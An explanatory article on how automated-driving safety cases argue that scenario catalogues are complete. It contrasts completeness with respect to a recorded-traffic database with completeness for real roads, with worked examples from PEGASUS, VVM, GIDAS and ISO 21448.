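# Completeness with respect to a database and with respect to the real world in safety arguments for automated driving

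## Scenarios, databases and safety arguments in automated driving

An automated driving system is the set of sensors, software and actuators that drives a road vehicle without constant human supervision. On the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body, this begins at Level 3, where the driver may look away from the road but must take over on request. At Level 4 the system needs no human to take over within set conditions, and at Level 5 it can drive wherever a human could. Because no one is ready to correct a mistake immediately, a developer needs good grounds before release for believing that the vehicle will handle the traffic it meets. Developers commonly test the vehicle on a finite set of traffic situations, and the strength of this evidence depends heavily on whether the set is complete. Showing that the set is complete with respect to a database of recorded traffic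 is not enough to show that it is complete with respect to the roads on which the vehicle will drive.

### Why distance driven cannot prove safety

Manufacturers mostly proved the safety of driver assistance systems, which leave a human in charge, by driving a large number of test kilometres. This method is impractical for automated driving because the failures that matter most are so rare that testing for them would take too many kilometres.

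Suppose that a vehicle has the same probability p of a fatal failure in every mile, and that the miles are independent of one another. The probability of driving n miles without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer who wants to claim with confidence C that the failure rate is below p must drive so far that a vehicle with rate p would have had only a 1 − C chance of a clean run:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C, and therefore n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

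For a very small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives the handier form

n = ln(1/(1 − C)) / p.

At 95% confidence the numerator is ln 20, or about 3, so the distance needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applies this calculation to American roads. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

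That distance is a lower bound because it assumes no deaths during the test. With a single death, the same reasoning gives about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing a fleet's fatality rate to be 20% better than that of human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or some 500 years for the same 100 cars. More common failures require less driving. A fleet would need 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to demonstrate the injury rate, and 1.6 million without a reported crash to demonstrate the crash rate. In the 2017 paper *Database Approach for the Sign-Off Process of Highly Automated Vehicles*, Pütz, Zlocki and colleagues cite German estimates of 240 million kilometres or more, depending on the benchmark. They also raise a practical objection, perhaps more serious than the distance itself, that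 a change to the system's functions would require driving the whole distance again.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet of 55 cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, its successor Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the figure in the RAND report. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, a statistically significant difference. The company still considers its mileage too small for a significant result on deaths alone and does not report them separately. The miles also combine many software releases, whereas the formula assumes one vehicle with a constant p. Waymo accumulated most of this distance by running the service whose safety was in question, so mileage on this scale can confirm a decision to deploy but is not available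 when that decision is made.

### From recorded traffic to tests

Most miles contain nothing that would distinguish a good system from a bad one. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, therefore propose varying the situations deliberately instead of waiting for them to occur. The unit of such testing is the scenario, a description of how a traffic situation develops over time, seen from one vehicle, called the ego vehicle.

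Much of the method grew out of PEGASUS, a research project funded by the German economics ministry, which ended in June 2019. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) was associated with the project, alongside 17 partners from science and industry. According to BASt, the project's example application was a "motorway chauffeur", a Level 3 system for motorways and similar roads. The project centred on a scenario database, which stores scenarios extracted from recorded traffic, test drives or accident records. The recordings do not have to come from automated vehicles, because the system will have to deal with what other road users do in everyday traffic.

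Pütz and colleagues describe how a recording becomes a test. The owners of the data first convert them to a common format. Software then calculates signals that the sensors did not record directly, such as the time left until a collision if nobody changes speed. For each moment, it estimates how likely it is that a given kind of scenario is under way, such as a cut-in, in which another car moves into the lane just ahead. The software cuts out snippets where the likelihood is high and groups those of the same kind. Each group gives distributions of values such as the gaps between cars and the speed at which they approach each other. Engineers select parameter combinations for testing from these distributions and attach information on how often the situation arises, how severe the outcome could be and how well a human driver could control it.

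Testing begins in simulation, which is cheap. Scenarios that need a human in the loop then go to a driving simulator, and those that depend on vehicle dynamics go to a test track where robots drive the surrounding cars. A field test comes last, and its recordings are added to the database. Some risks need a separate data source from the start. For instance, confusion about whether the human or the system is driving does not occur in recordings of ordinary cars, so Pütz and colleagues suggest driving simulator studies for it.

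The result is a scenario catalogue, the finite set of scenario categories and hazards from which the developer makes tests. A scenario category is a class of scenarios that share a description, such as "cut-in in front of the vehicle".

### Functional, logical and concrete scenarios

Engineers can describe the same cut-in in words, as ranges of values or as exact values. The field still uses the names that Menzel and colleagues gave these levels of description. The numbers below are illustrative.

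| Level | What it contains | The cut-in at this level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional scenario | A description in words | On a two-lane motorway, a slower car changes into the ego vehicle's lane just ahead of it |
| Logical scenario | Parameters with ranges, optionally with probability distributions and conditions linking them | Ego speed 80–130 km/h; other car 5–40 km/h slower; gap 5–60 m; lane change takes 2–7 s |
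| Concrete scenario | One value for each parameter | Ego speed 110 km/h; other car 25 km/h slower; gap 18 m; lane change takes 4 s |

In the concrete case, the ego vehicle closes the gap at about 7 metres per second, so it will hit the other car in about 2.6 seconds unless one of them reacts. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) follows the usual definition of a test case as a scenario with pass and fail criteria. Here, one criterion might be that the cars never touch.

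A concrete scenario taken from a recording differs from one written for a test, though the original definitions were vague about this. A recording fixes what every car did, including the ego vehicle, whereas a test has to leave the ego vehicle's behavior open because the test is meant to find out how it behaves. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) formally separates the two. It treats the recorded scenario as a complete history of the traffic over a period, and the test scenario as a starting scene that leaves open the models governing how the road users then behave.

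A logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many concrete ones, and the developer can run only some of them. Testing every combination of ten values for each of the four parameters above takes 10,000 tests, and a realistic description has many more parameters. Any grid leaves gaps between its points. To infer that the vehicle is safe in a gap because it was safe on either side, the developer has to assume that small changes in the parameters cause only small changes in behaviour. Neurohr and colleagues doubt that this holds for perception software based on machine learning, which can misclassify an object after a minor change in the input. So even if a catalogue contains the right category, the tests may miss the dangerous values within it.

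Analysts can also sort recordings back into the catalogue. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how an analyst finds concrete scenarios in test-drive data and assigns each one to a logical scenario whose parameter ranges contain its values. If no such logical scenario exists, the analyst has to create one.

### The operational design domain and the safety case

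A safety claim for an automated vehicle covers only its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to work, including types of road, weather, speeds and times of day. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of automated trucks that drive between logistics hubs. Their ODD includes motorways and slip roads and excludes heavy snowfall. A truck caught in heavy snow has left its ODD and must detect this and bring itself to a safe state. The developer chooses the conditions in the ODD, but nobody chooses the conditions that the system actually meets once deployed, which make up the target operational domain.

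The developer justifies release with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. In the car industry, "acceptably safe" means free of unreasonable risk, so a safety case does not have to show that no accidents will happen. Regulators also require such an argument for type approval.

Many authors draw the argument as a diagram in the Goal Structuring Notation. A *goal* is a claim the developer wants to support, and a *strategy* explains how a goal breaks down into smaller goals. *Context* elements fix what the words refer to, for instance by giving the ODD, and *assumptions* are statements that the argument relies on without proving them. *Solutions*, at the bottom of the diagram, point to evidence such as test reports. In the example by Loba and colleagues, the top goal is that the vehicle causes no unreasonable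 risk when it leaves its ODD. The strategy splits the argument into monitoring and response, and the smaller goals from their general template are that the vehicle determines the conditions correctly and that it recognises an exit when one occurs. Neither of these goals requires the vehicle to react, so the argument has a gap even though the diagram is well-formed. Loba and colleagues add the missing goal by hand and treat its absence as a flaw in the template.

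Suppose a safety case based on scenario tests has the top goal that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk within its ODD. This is divided into a smaller goal for each category in the catalogue, such as "the vehicle handles cut-ins safely", with results from simulation and the test track as evidence. The top goal can still be false when all the smaller goals are true, if the roads contain a dangerous kind of scenario that the catalogue lacks. Inferring the top goal from the smaller ones therefore requires assuming that the catalogue is complete. A carelessly written safety case leaves this assumption out of its diagram.

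### Open context and the four areas of ISO 21448

The assumption matters because nobody can list everything that happens on a road. Engineers describe traffic as an open context, an environment that nobody can fully specify at design time because it is too complex, too unpredictable or still changing. Neurohr and colleagues note that a set of scenario classes that is complete when the developer draws it up may be incomplete by the time the vehicle is on sale. New kinds of vehicle appear, traffic rules change, and human drivers may start to behave differently around automated cars. Menzel and colleagues go further and state in a footnote that a complete set of requirements is impossible for the higher levels of automation.

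ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is the standard that deals with this most directly. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a software crash. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, because the specification left something out or the system performs less well than the situation demands. For example, a working camera may be unable to make out a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developer knows of them and whether they are hazardous for the system.

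| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

If tests show that a vehicle brakes too late when a motorcycle cuts in at dusk, the scenario belongs to Area 2. The developer can improve the sensors or restrict the ODD to daylight, and then show by testing or analysis that the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers can't treat Area 3 scenarios this directly, or even give an example for their own vehicle, because writing a scenario down moves it into Area 2. They can search for Area 3 scenarios through analysis, simulation and driving on real roads, but they have to judge indirectly how much of Area 3 remains.

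A database helps with the search, because it contains situations that no expert had thought of. It also makes the word "complete" ambiguous. Pütz and colleagues wrote that the sign-off of an automated vehicle "strongly depends on the verification of completeness", meaning that the tests cover the system's functional scope and all relevant scenarios. They did not specify whether that meant all those in the data or all those on the road. Galbas (2020), in a set of slides on the later German project VVM, posed the narrower question of whether the analysis has explained all relevant phenomena in the data basis. An analyst can answer that by going through the data, but even if the answer is yes, relevant phenomena that are missing from the data may still occur on the road.

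Database completeness is the claim that the catalogue captures everything relevant in the database, while real-world completeness is the claim that it captures everything relevant that can occur where the vehicle will drive. Database completeness also has a formal definition with a stated error bound.

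## Completeness with respect to a database

Werner Damm and Roland Galbas introduced this definition in *Exploiting Learning and Scenario-based Specification Languages for the Verification and Validation* (2018), as part of a plan for building scenario catalogues from recorded traffic. Damm worked at OFFIS, a computer science institute in Oldenburg, and Galbas at the car supplier Bosch. They write DB for the scenario database. Each entry is a sequence of time-stamped data showing how one traffic situation developed.

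Analysts first apply a risk metric to every entry to find the accidents and near-accidents, and then look for the hazards behind them. A hazard here is a predicate, a statement that is either true or false of each recorded scenario, such as "the road is icy" or "the lateral distance is too small". A set H of hazards is *DB complete* for explaining accidents if

P(H has missed something observable in DB that contributed to an accident in DB) < α.

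Damm and Galbas call the bound on the right a confidence level and write it cl. But α is an error bound, because lower values are stricter. A bound of 0.01 allows a 1% chance that something is missing, while almost any list would satisfy a bound of 0.99. The confidence level in the usual statistical sense, where higher values are stricter, would be 1 − α.

Under this definition, a factor counts as missing from H only if it is observable in DB and contributed to an accident in DB. This excludes hazards that have killed people elsewhere but never caused an accident recorded in DB, as well as factors that contributed to a recorded accident but cannot be observed in the data.

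It is less clear what the probability refers to, because DB is a fixed collection and H either lacks something or does not. Suppose that DB contains 10,000 accidents and that H covers everything except wet tram rails, which contributed to one of them. If the probability is that a randomly chosen accident involves something missing from H, it is 1 in 10,000, and H passes at α = 0.001. If it is the probability that H lacks anything at all, H fails because the tram rails are missing. The wording fits this stricter reading better.

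On the stricter reading, the uncertainty has to come from the analysis itself. For instance, labels can be wrong, and Damm and Galbas ask for labels close to the ground truth with a known error. The analysts may also have read only some of the entries. If they check 300 accidents drawn at random and find no omission, they can use the formula for failure-free miles to be 95% confident that omissions affect less than about 1% of the accidents in DB, though some could remain.

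### Finding the necessary hazards

Damm and Galbas admit a hazard p to H if it is *DB-necessary* for at least one type of accident in DB. This means that no scenario in DB without p led to an accident of that type. If A(s) stands for "scenario s ended in an accident of type A" and p(s) for "p is true of s", the condition is

A(s) ⇒ p(s) for every s in DB.

(Their own wording is about scenarios that do not contain "a subset of p", presumably because a predicate such as "icy road" groups several phenomena, such as black ice and packed snow, and any one of them is enough.)

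They find these hazards by adapting counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a technique from the formal verification of complex systems. It starts from a coarse description, looks for a case that does not fit and adds enough detail to accommodate it. Here the coarse description is a set H₀ of known hazards from OpenSCENARIO, an industry initiative that was drawing up a common vocabulary for traffic scenarios. A counterexample is a type of accident that H₀ does not explain. The analysts, or a learning algorithm, then add a new hazard or refine an existing one, and repeat this until every accident type in DB has its necessary hazards.

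In the paper's example, cars have crashed into trees in curves, and the only hazard in H₀ is "wet road surface". Many cars take wet curves without crashing, so this hazard does little to explain the crashes. It becomes causally relevant only when refined to a level of water that causes aquaplaning, in which the tyres ride up on a film of water and lose grip.

Eight invented drives through the same curve are enough to follow the loop by hand.

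| Drive | Water film | Speed | Gap to the car ahead | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 mm | 90 km/h | 60 m | No accident |
| 2 | 0.5 mm | 90 km/h | 55 m | No accident |
| 3 | 4 mm | 50 km/h | 40 m | No accident |
| 4 | 4 mm | 95 km/h | 70 m | Hits a tree |
| 5 | 5 mm | 90 km/h | 65 m | Hits a tree |
| 6 | 0 mm | 80 km/h | 8 m | Hits the car ahead |
| 7 | 1 mm | 70 km/h | 7 m | Hits the car ahead |
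| 8 | 0 mm | 60 km/h | 45 m | No accident |

The road was wet in both tree crashes (drives 4 and 5), so "wet road" is DB-necessary for tree crashes. But the road was also wet in drives 2, 3 and 7, and none of those cars hit a tree. Requiring at least 3 mm of water rules out drives 2 and 7. Also requiring a speed of at least 80 km/h rules out drive 3, where the water was deep but the car was slow. The combination of deep water and high speed can stand for aquaplaning. It is still DB-necessary for tree crashes, and every drive in the database that meets both conditions ended in one.

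The collisions with the car ahead need a separate hazard. Drive 6 took place on a dry road, so "wet road" is not necessary for them, and nothing else in H₀ could explain them. A gap of less than 10 m occurred only in drives 6 and 7. With H = {aquaplaning, short gap}, both accident types have a necessary hazard and the loop stops.

"Wet road" was DB-necessary for tree crashes from the start, as "the car was moving" would be, so necessity was not the reason for refining it to "aquaplaning". A predicate can divide the eight drives into those that satisfy it and those that do not in 2⁸ = 256 ways. It is DB-necessary for tree crashes whenever drives 4 and 5 both satisfy it. The other six drives can fall on either side, so this is true of 2⁶ = 64 of the 256 ways. In only one of these 64 does no other drive satisfy the predicate. Damm and Galbas define only necessity, but their loop also searches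 for cases where the known hazards are not *sufficient* to explain an accident, and most of the refinement comes from this search. Even the two conditions together do not identify a cause, since "a gap of more than 60 m" is also true of exactly drives 4 and 5.

Damm and Galbas argue that the refinement can end even though water depth and speed vary continuously. People could not learn to drive, they say, if traffic had no underlying structure, and they assume that machine learning can find that structure in the data. For example, a driver who wants to change lanes does not need the exact distance and speed of every car behind, only whether the lane is clear, the gap is comfortable, the gap demands skill or the manoeuvre is impossible. They also point to results in formal verification, where a finite number of predicates can be enough to decide whether a system with infinitely many states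 is safe, provided that the system is robust to small disturbances. The analogy seems fair for the motion of cars, but, as they admit, traffic belongs to a much more complex class of systems than those the results cover.

### Causes missing from the record

Suppose a ninth drive took place on a dry road at 60 km/h with a gap of 45 m, and the car hit a tree because a lorry had spilled diesel in the curve. The table has no column for diesel. Drive 9 matches drive 8, which ended without an accident, in every column, so any predicate built from these columns that is true of drive 9 is also true of drive 8. Aquaplaning is also no longer necessary for tree crashes. An analyst can treat drive 9 as a separate accident type, but refinement cannot distinguish it from drive 8.

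In drive 9, the analyst can at least see that something is missing. If the diesel had been on the road in drive 5 instead, aquaplaning would have seemed to explain the crash and nobody would have looked further. Under a strict reading of the definition, the diesel does not count as missing from H in either case, because it is not observable in DB. Drive 9 therefore keeps the loop from finishing even though H satisfies the definition.

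The water film in the table was once such a missing column. Research teams in the German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS) have documented and reconstructed traffic accidents since 1999. According to a conference abstract in the archive of BASt, accident databases held no measurements of grip or water depth until the accident research institute VUFO and the tyre maker Michelin developed a method for taking them at the scene. The Dresden team began taking these measurements in June 2009, with a device that measures water depth to a tenth of a millimetre, and the abstract reports measurements for more than 700 accidents. Before then, an analyst using GIDAS could have established that a road was wet, but would have had no measured depth to narrow the hazard to aquaplaning.

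If DB includes raw recordings such as video, the diesel may be visible even though nobody has labelled it, and an analyst can go back and add the column. This is impossible if DB contains only labels. Damm and Galbas acknowledge that starting from the OpenSCENARIO vocabulary means treating only the objects in it as relevant, and they expect the loop to extend the vocabulary. More recent methods that describe scenarios by a fixed set of tags have the same weakness. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) criticises them for depending heavily on expert knowledge and being unable to detect an unknown scenario that the tags do not cover.

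### Completeness of a test catalogue

Damm and Galbas also apply the term "DB-complete" to a set of test scenarios. A test catalogue is DB-complete if, for every combination of hazards, road users and elementary traffic situations, the remaining probability that the vehicle fails to reduce the risk to an accepted level is below α. This definition concerns how a vehicle that complies with the catalogue will behave, unlike the definition for hazards, which concerns omissions from a list.

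The developer cannot establish this directly from recordings, because the vehicle under test was not in them, and therefore needs simulated road users that respond to the vehicle. Damm and Galbas assume that every scenario in DB is built from a finite set of elementary situations, such as entering a roundabout with a given number of lanes. For each kind of road user in each kind of situation, they fit a probabilistic hybrid automaton to the recorded behaviour. This is a model that switches at random between modes, such as "follow the lane" and "brake", and whose state changes continuously within each mode. The simulated road users break traffic rules about as often as real ones do, because the models are meant to reproduce the recordings.

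The simulation then generates scenarios from these models and adds hazards from H. Whenever it produces a situation in which complying with the catalogue does not control the risk, the developer refines the catalogue and repeats the simulation. The accepted level of risk also comes from recorded accidents. Damm and Galbas use GIDAS as their reference for how well human drivers control each kind of situation and require the automated vehicle to do at least as well, with stricter requirements for common classes of serious accident.

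To decide when to stop, they rely on statistical model checking, which estimates how often a model violates a stated property by running it many times at random. If k of n independent runs fail, the estimate of the failure probability is k/n. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, this estimate is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

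For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 this gives about 18,400 runs, and for ε = 0.001 about 1.8 million. The bound must hold for *every* combination, which makes this much harder. Twenty hazards, each present or absent, 30 traffic situations and eight kinds of road user already give about 250 million combinations. If each estimate had a 5% chance of being off by more than ε, millions of them could be. A much smaller δ fixes this with a modest increase in n, because n grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, but nobody could run even 18,400 simulations for each of 250 million combinations. The developer would have to show that most of them do not matter or cannot occur.

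Rare hazards are a further difficulty because most random runs would not contain them. Damm and Galbas propose guided simulation, which steers the simulated environment towards higher risk. The analyst must then correct for the steering to recover the true failure probability. If aquaplaning occurs in one curve in 10,000 according to the fitted model, and the guided simulation produces it in one curve in ten, each aquaplaning run should count as a thousandth of a run. The result can be no more accurate than the figure of one in 10,000, which comes from the database.

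An analyst can settle some of these questions exactly and only estimate the answers to others.

| Question | How an analyst answers it | Form of the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is a hazard DB-necessary for a type of accident? | Go through every entry | Yes or no, if the labels are right |
| Does some accident in DB lack a hazard from H? | Go through every entry | Yes or no, if the labels are right |
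| Are the labels right? | Compare a sample with the ground truth | An estimated error rate |
| Do the simulated road users behave like the recorded ones? | Compare the model with recordings | A measure of fit |
| How often does the vehicle fail to control the risk? | Run the simulation many times | An estimated probability, valid within the model |

Running more simulations reduces the error in the last row but not in the row above it. If simulated pedestrians never turn back halfway across the road, a million runs give a precise failure rate for a world in which no pedestrian does so. Damm and Galbas concede that their analysis "hinges greatly on our ability to learn such environmental models", and they say that pedestrian models still need significant research.

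### Perfect observation and perfect control

So far the procedure has assumed perfect observation and perfect control. The vehicle detects every road user and every hazard in H without error, and it carries out whatever it decides to do, so a failed test can only be due to a bad decision. Perfect observation also means that the analyst can correctly classify every road user in the database.

Damm and Galbas relax the assumption of perfect observation in three steps. First, they repeat the search for hazards for each type of sensor, looking for conditions that explain perception failures instead of accidents. For a camera, these might include low sun and heavy rain. This search requires driving a test vehicle through a test field whose sensors are synchronised with the vehicle's, so that an analyst can compare what the vehicle detected with what was there. Next, they estimate how often perception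 fails when none of these conditions is present. Finally, they inject both kinds of perception failure into the simulation at the rates they have learned, along with component failures.

The sensor hazards only have to be DB complete, so the set of hazards is limited by what the database records. It will not include a condition that confuses a camera but never occurred in the test field. If a condition like this did occur but nobody recorded it, the failures it caused may still appear among the unexplained ones. The simulation will then spread those failures evenly over all conditions, although on the road they might occur every time the car passes a particular kind of sign.

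For perfect control, Damm and Galbas treat the failure rates of components as known, since estimating them is a standard part of safety analysis. Where the system hands over to a human driver, they need a statistical model of how well drivers cope with a given level of risk. They leave attacks on the vehicle's software to a separate analysis. They also leave to another paper the mathematical proof that it is enough to test decisions, perception and control one after the other. The proof matters because failures can interact. For example, a vehicle that brakes well on a wet road but detects pedestrians slightly late on a dry one may be unable to stop for a pedestrian on a wet road.

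### The limit that the authors set

Damm and Galbas restrict their result to traffic that resembles the database. The catalogue will not suffice for type approval in areas where the kinds of hazard, their probabilities or road users' behaviour differ significantly from those in the database. They write that the process can demonstrate compliance with the catalogue at any chosen confidence level as long as driving in the field matches the recorded distributions.

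Suppose that aquaplaning occurs in one curve in 10,000 and that a vehicle fails to control the risk in 1% of those curves. Aquaplaning then causes one failure per million curves. On roads where it is five times as common, the same vehicle has five such failures per million curves, even though it has passed the same tests and H is still DB complete. We cannot determine from DB alone whether the distributions match, because that also depends on the road.

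### What became of the programme

Damm and Galbas leave the formal justification of their loop to an unnamed companion paper. It is probably *Perspectives on the Validation and Verification of Machine Learning Systems*, by Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, which appeared at a 2018 symposium on artificial intelligence. In the abstract of an undated talk, *What to verify if your driving functions depend on machine learning*, Fränzle proposes a related approach that combines statistical guarantees about how well learned software generalises from individual data points with the architecture of the driving function and constraints from the physical world. This would help to verify a vehicle that perceives its surroundings through machine learning, so it is more relevant to relaxing the assumption of perfect observation than to the search for hazards.

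The search continued in VVM, the successor to PEGASUS for driving in cities. According to Galbas, the project ran from July 2019 to June 2023 with 23 partners and a budget of €47 million. *Criticality Analysis for the Verification and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, by Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, including Galbas, describes its method, the criticality analysis. The method is meant to reduce the open context of traffic to a finite and manageable set of factors that explain how critical situations arise.

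They call these factors criticality phenomena. A phenomenon doesn't have to be DB-necessary to qualify, only associated with increased criticality, where criticality is the combined risk to everyone involved if the situation continues. The standard example is occlusion, where something blocks the view of another road user. Neurohr (2021), in *Criticality Analysis as part of the VVMethods Safety Argumentation*, found occlusion in 2,701 of 12,394 urban accidents involving a passenger car, or about 22%. That is a strong reason to include it in the catalogue, but it is not DB-necessary for urban accidents in general, because the other 78% happened without it. It might be necessary for a narrower type of accident, such as collisions with children who run out between parked cars. Neurohr also states that the analysis assumes the number of relevant phenomena is limited and that they leave traces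 in a growing body of data.

Babisch, Neurohr and colleagues (2023) then carried out the search on a large scale in *Leveraging the GIDAS Database for the Criticality Analysis of Automated Driving Systems*. They started from 166 candidate phenomena and were able to translate 116 of them into database queries. The other 50 could have contributed to any number of the accidents undetected. Some of them may be unimportant, but the analyst cannot learn that from GIDAS.

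The results for the 116 phenomena allow a rough check of the catalogue against the accident record. In *Identification and Analysis of Criticality Phenomena within the GIDAS database*, Schoenawa and Neurohr report 12,997 urban accidents with a passenger car. None of the phenomena was present in 94 of these, or 0.7%. Damm and Galbas would treat these cases as counterexamples and refine the catalogue until it explained them. The catalogue does not necessarily explain the other 99.3%, since a phenomenon can be present without having contributed to the accident. The most common number of phenomena in an accident was five, and two accidents had 17. These counts do not show which phenomena contributed. For example, one fatal accident with 16 phenomena took place at night in the rain, at an intersection with tram rails, and involved a pedestrian in dark clothing and a road user who ran a red light.

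GIDAS also contains only accidents in which someone was hurt. In the invented table, only drives 4 to 7 would remain. Among these, "a speed of at least 85 km/h" is true of both tree crashes and false of both other collisions, so it appears to explain the tree crashes perfectly. Drives 1 and 2, which passed through the curve at 90 km/h without trouble, refute this explanation, but an accident database would not include them. An analyst can therefore use GIDAS to compare types of accident, but needs recordings of ordinary traffic to see how often a hazard is harmless.

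Finding near-accidents in recordings of ordinary traffic requires a metric, and the metrics are unreliable. *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison of the best-known metric, the time left until a collision, with a human rater's judgement of simulated scenarios. At its best threshold, the metric found about 71% of the scenarios the rater considered critical. In another experiment, the VVM partners simulated 100,000 variants of a pedestrian crossing in front of a car and scored them with several metrics, which disagreed about large parts of the parameter space. One metric assigned a value close to its maximum to a car that had stopped safely just before the crossing. If the metric misses a near-accident, nobody looks for the hazard behind it, and H can seem complete because there was less to explain.

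The project went furthest with the causes of reduced friction, a more general form of the aquaplaning example. Its causal diagram has more than 40 variables, including the wetness of the road, the type and pressure of the tyres and the planned steering. However, it covers only a car on a curved road or at a junction, with no other relevant vehicle nearby. Neurohr and colleagues note that one cannot reconstruct reduced friction simply by looking at existing data, so vehicles have to record suitable measurements from the start. By the end of the project, they had applied both the causal analysis and the automated processing of scenarios for simulation to only a few phenomena. An annex of ISO 34502, a 2022 standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, includes the method.

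In the 2023 report, Neurohr and colleagues suggest claiming that a catalogue of phenomena is saturated, an idea they credit to Damm and Galbas. They explicitly do not claim that a complete catalogue is possible. A catalogue is saturated when new data and knowledge no longer reveal strong associations that it fails to explain. Saturation is a weaker claim than DB completeness because it has no error bound, and Neurohr and colleagues add that it needs regular checks against new data because traffic keeps changing.

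## Completeness with respect to the real world, and how coverage differs

A saturated or DB-complete catalogue is only as good as the data behind it, whereas a safety case needs a claim about the road. Damm and Galbas did not define real-world completeness, but their condition for the database is easy to adapt:

P(H has missed something that can contribute to an accident in the target operational domain) < α.

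For completeness with respect to the real world, spilled diesel counts as missing from the hazard catalogue H even if no recording in the database DB shows it. An analyst therefore cannot establish completeness by checking every entry in DB. In an open context H almost certainly lacks some hazard, so no catalogue will pass if the probability is that of any omission at all. A more useful reading is the probability that a hazard the vehicle meets is missing from H. A developer might hope to show that this is below one in a million, which allows omissions as long as the vehicle rarely meets the omitted hazards.

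### Three gaps between the catalogue and the road

The recorded data and the ODD lie between the catalogue and the road. Let C be the relevant kinds of situation in the catalogue, D those in the data, O those that can occur within the ODD and T those that can occur in the target operational domain. Real-world completeness means that T ⊆ C, or in words, that everything in T is also in C. A developer can try to reach this conclusion through the chain

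T ⊆ O ⊆ D ⊆ C.

Each link can fail separately. For a motorway system, there is a gap between the catalogue and the data if the recordings show motorcycles cutting in but the catalogue has no such category. There is a gap between the data and the ODD if the ODD allows fog but nobody recorded any, and between the ODD and the target operational domain if the vehicle meets a horse on the carriageway but the ODD description does not include animals.

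The chain is sufficient for real-world completeness but not necessary, because experts can also catalogue hazards that appear in no recording. Pütz and colleagues suggest this for confusion about who is driving. Expert input only helps with hazards that somebody thinks of.

If the links hold only approximately, their errors add up. Any situation on the road that is missing from C is either outside O, in O but not in D, or in D but not in C. If each of these groups makes up at most 1% of the situations the vehicle meets, the catalogue misses at most 3% of them. But this sum is valid only if all three figures are shares of what the vehicle meets on the road. The published measures are shares of labels, seconds of recording or road users, so a developer cannot add them directly.

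### Rival definitions

Two 2024 papers define completeness and coverage differently, although the same European research project, SUNRISE, supported both. In *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts*, Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein (2024) treat completeness as a binary property of a scenario concept, which is a set of scenario categories with their definitions and the relations between them. A scenario concept is complete enough for a given use case if it adequately captures every relevant driving situation. Coverage is a quantity that measures how well a set of scenarios or parameter values represents an ODD or some other predefined set.

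They use "completeness" only for categories because nobody can describe every concrete scenario in a continuous space. A catalogue either has a category for cut-ins or lacks one. If it has one, the recorded cut-ins may cover most of the possible gaps and speeds, or only a few.

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) distinguishes the claims by what the analyst compares the scenarios with, which is the ODD for Type I and the driving data for Type II. Each type has a coverage question and a completeness question.

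| | Coverage | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Type I** | Do the collected scenarios cover every relevant aspect of the ODD? | Do the driving data contain every relevant detail of the ODD? |
| **Type II** | Do the collected scenarios cover every relevant aspect of the driving data? | Do the collected scenarios describe every relevant detail of the driving data? |

Completeness with respect to the real world is similar to coverage, but completeness here means that no values are missing from the data. If the sensors failed to record some of the surrounding cars, the scenarios extracted from the recording may still cover every aspect on the analyst's list. Coverage would then be high even though the data are incomplete. De Gelder and colleagues treat this kind of completeness as a matter of degree and leave measuring it to future research.

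A year later, the review *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) treated completeness as a property of a single scenario. It uses "coverage" for breadth and "completeness" for the depth of each scenario's description. A description of a cut-in that omits the other car's speed is incomplete, however many cut-ins the database holds. Of the six kinds of metric in the review, completeness has received the least discussion in the literature. The practical tools the review describes check whether a scenario file follows a prescribed format, so a file in which two cars drive through each other can pass.

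All these definitions depend on the word "relevant". The colour of the car in front is relevant if the system reacts to it. Radar cannot detect colour, so leaving colours out of a catalogue does not make it less complete for a system that relies on radar alone. The same catalogue can therefore be complete for one vehicle and incomplete for another. The review points out that Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein never explain what "adequately" means, so two analysts could disagree about whether their yes-or-no property holds.

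Coverage has other meanings too. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, propose the ratio

r = (number of different tests verified safe) / (minimum number of tests required for the ODD).

A failed test lowers this figure, whereas a recorded scenario counts towards a database's coverage regardless of how an automated vehicle would handle it. Zhao and colleagues assume "optimistically" that the field has agreed on how much of the space of possible scenarios a single test can represent. Another metric in the 2025 review is the share of artificial neurons in the vehicle's neural networks that become active at least once during testing.

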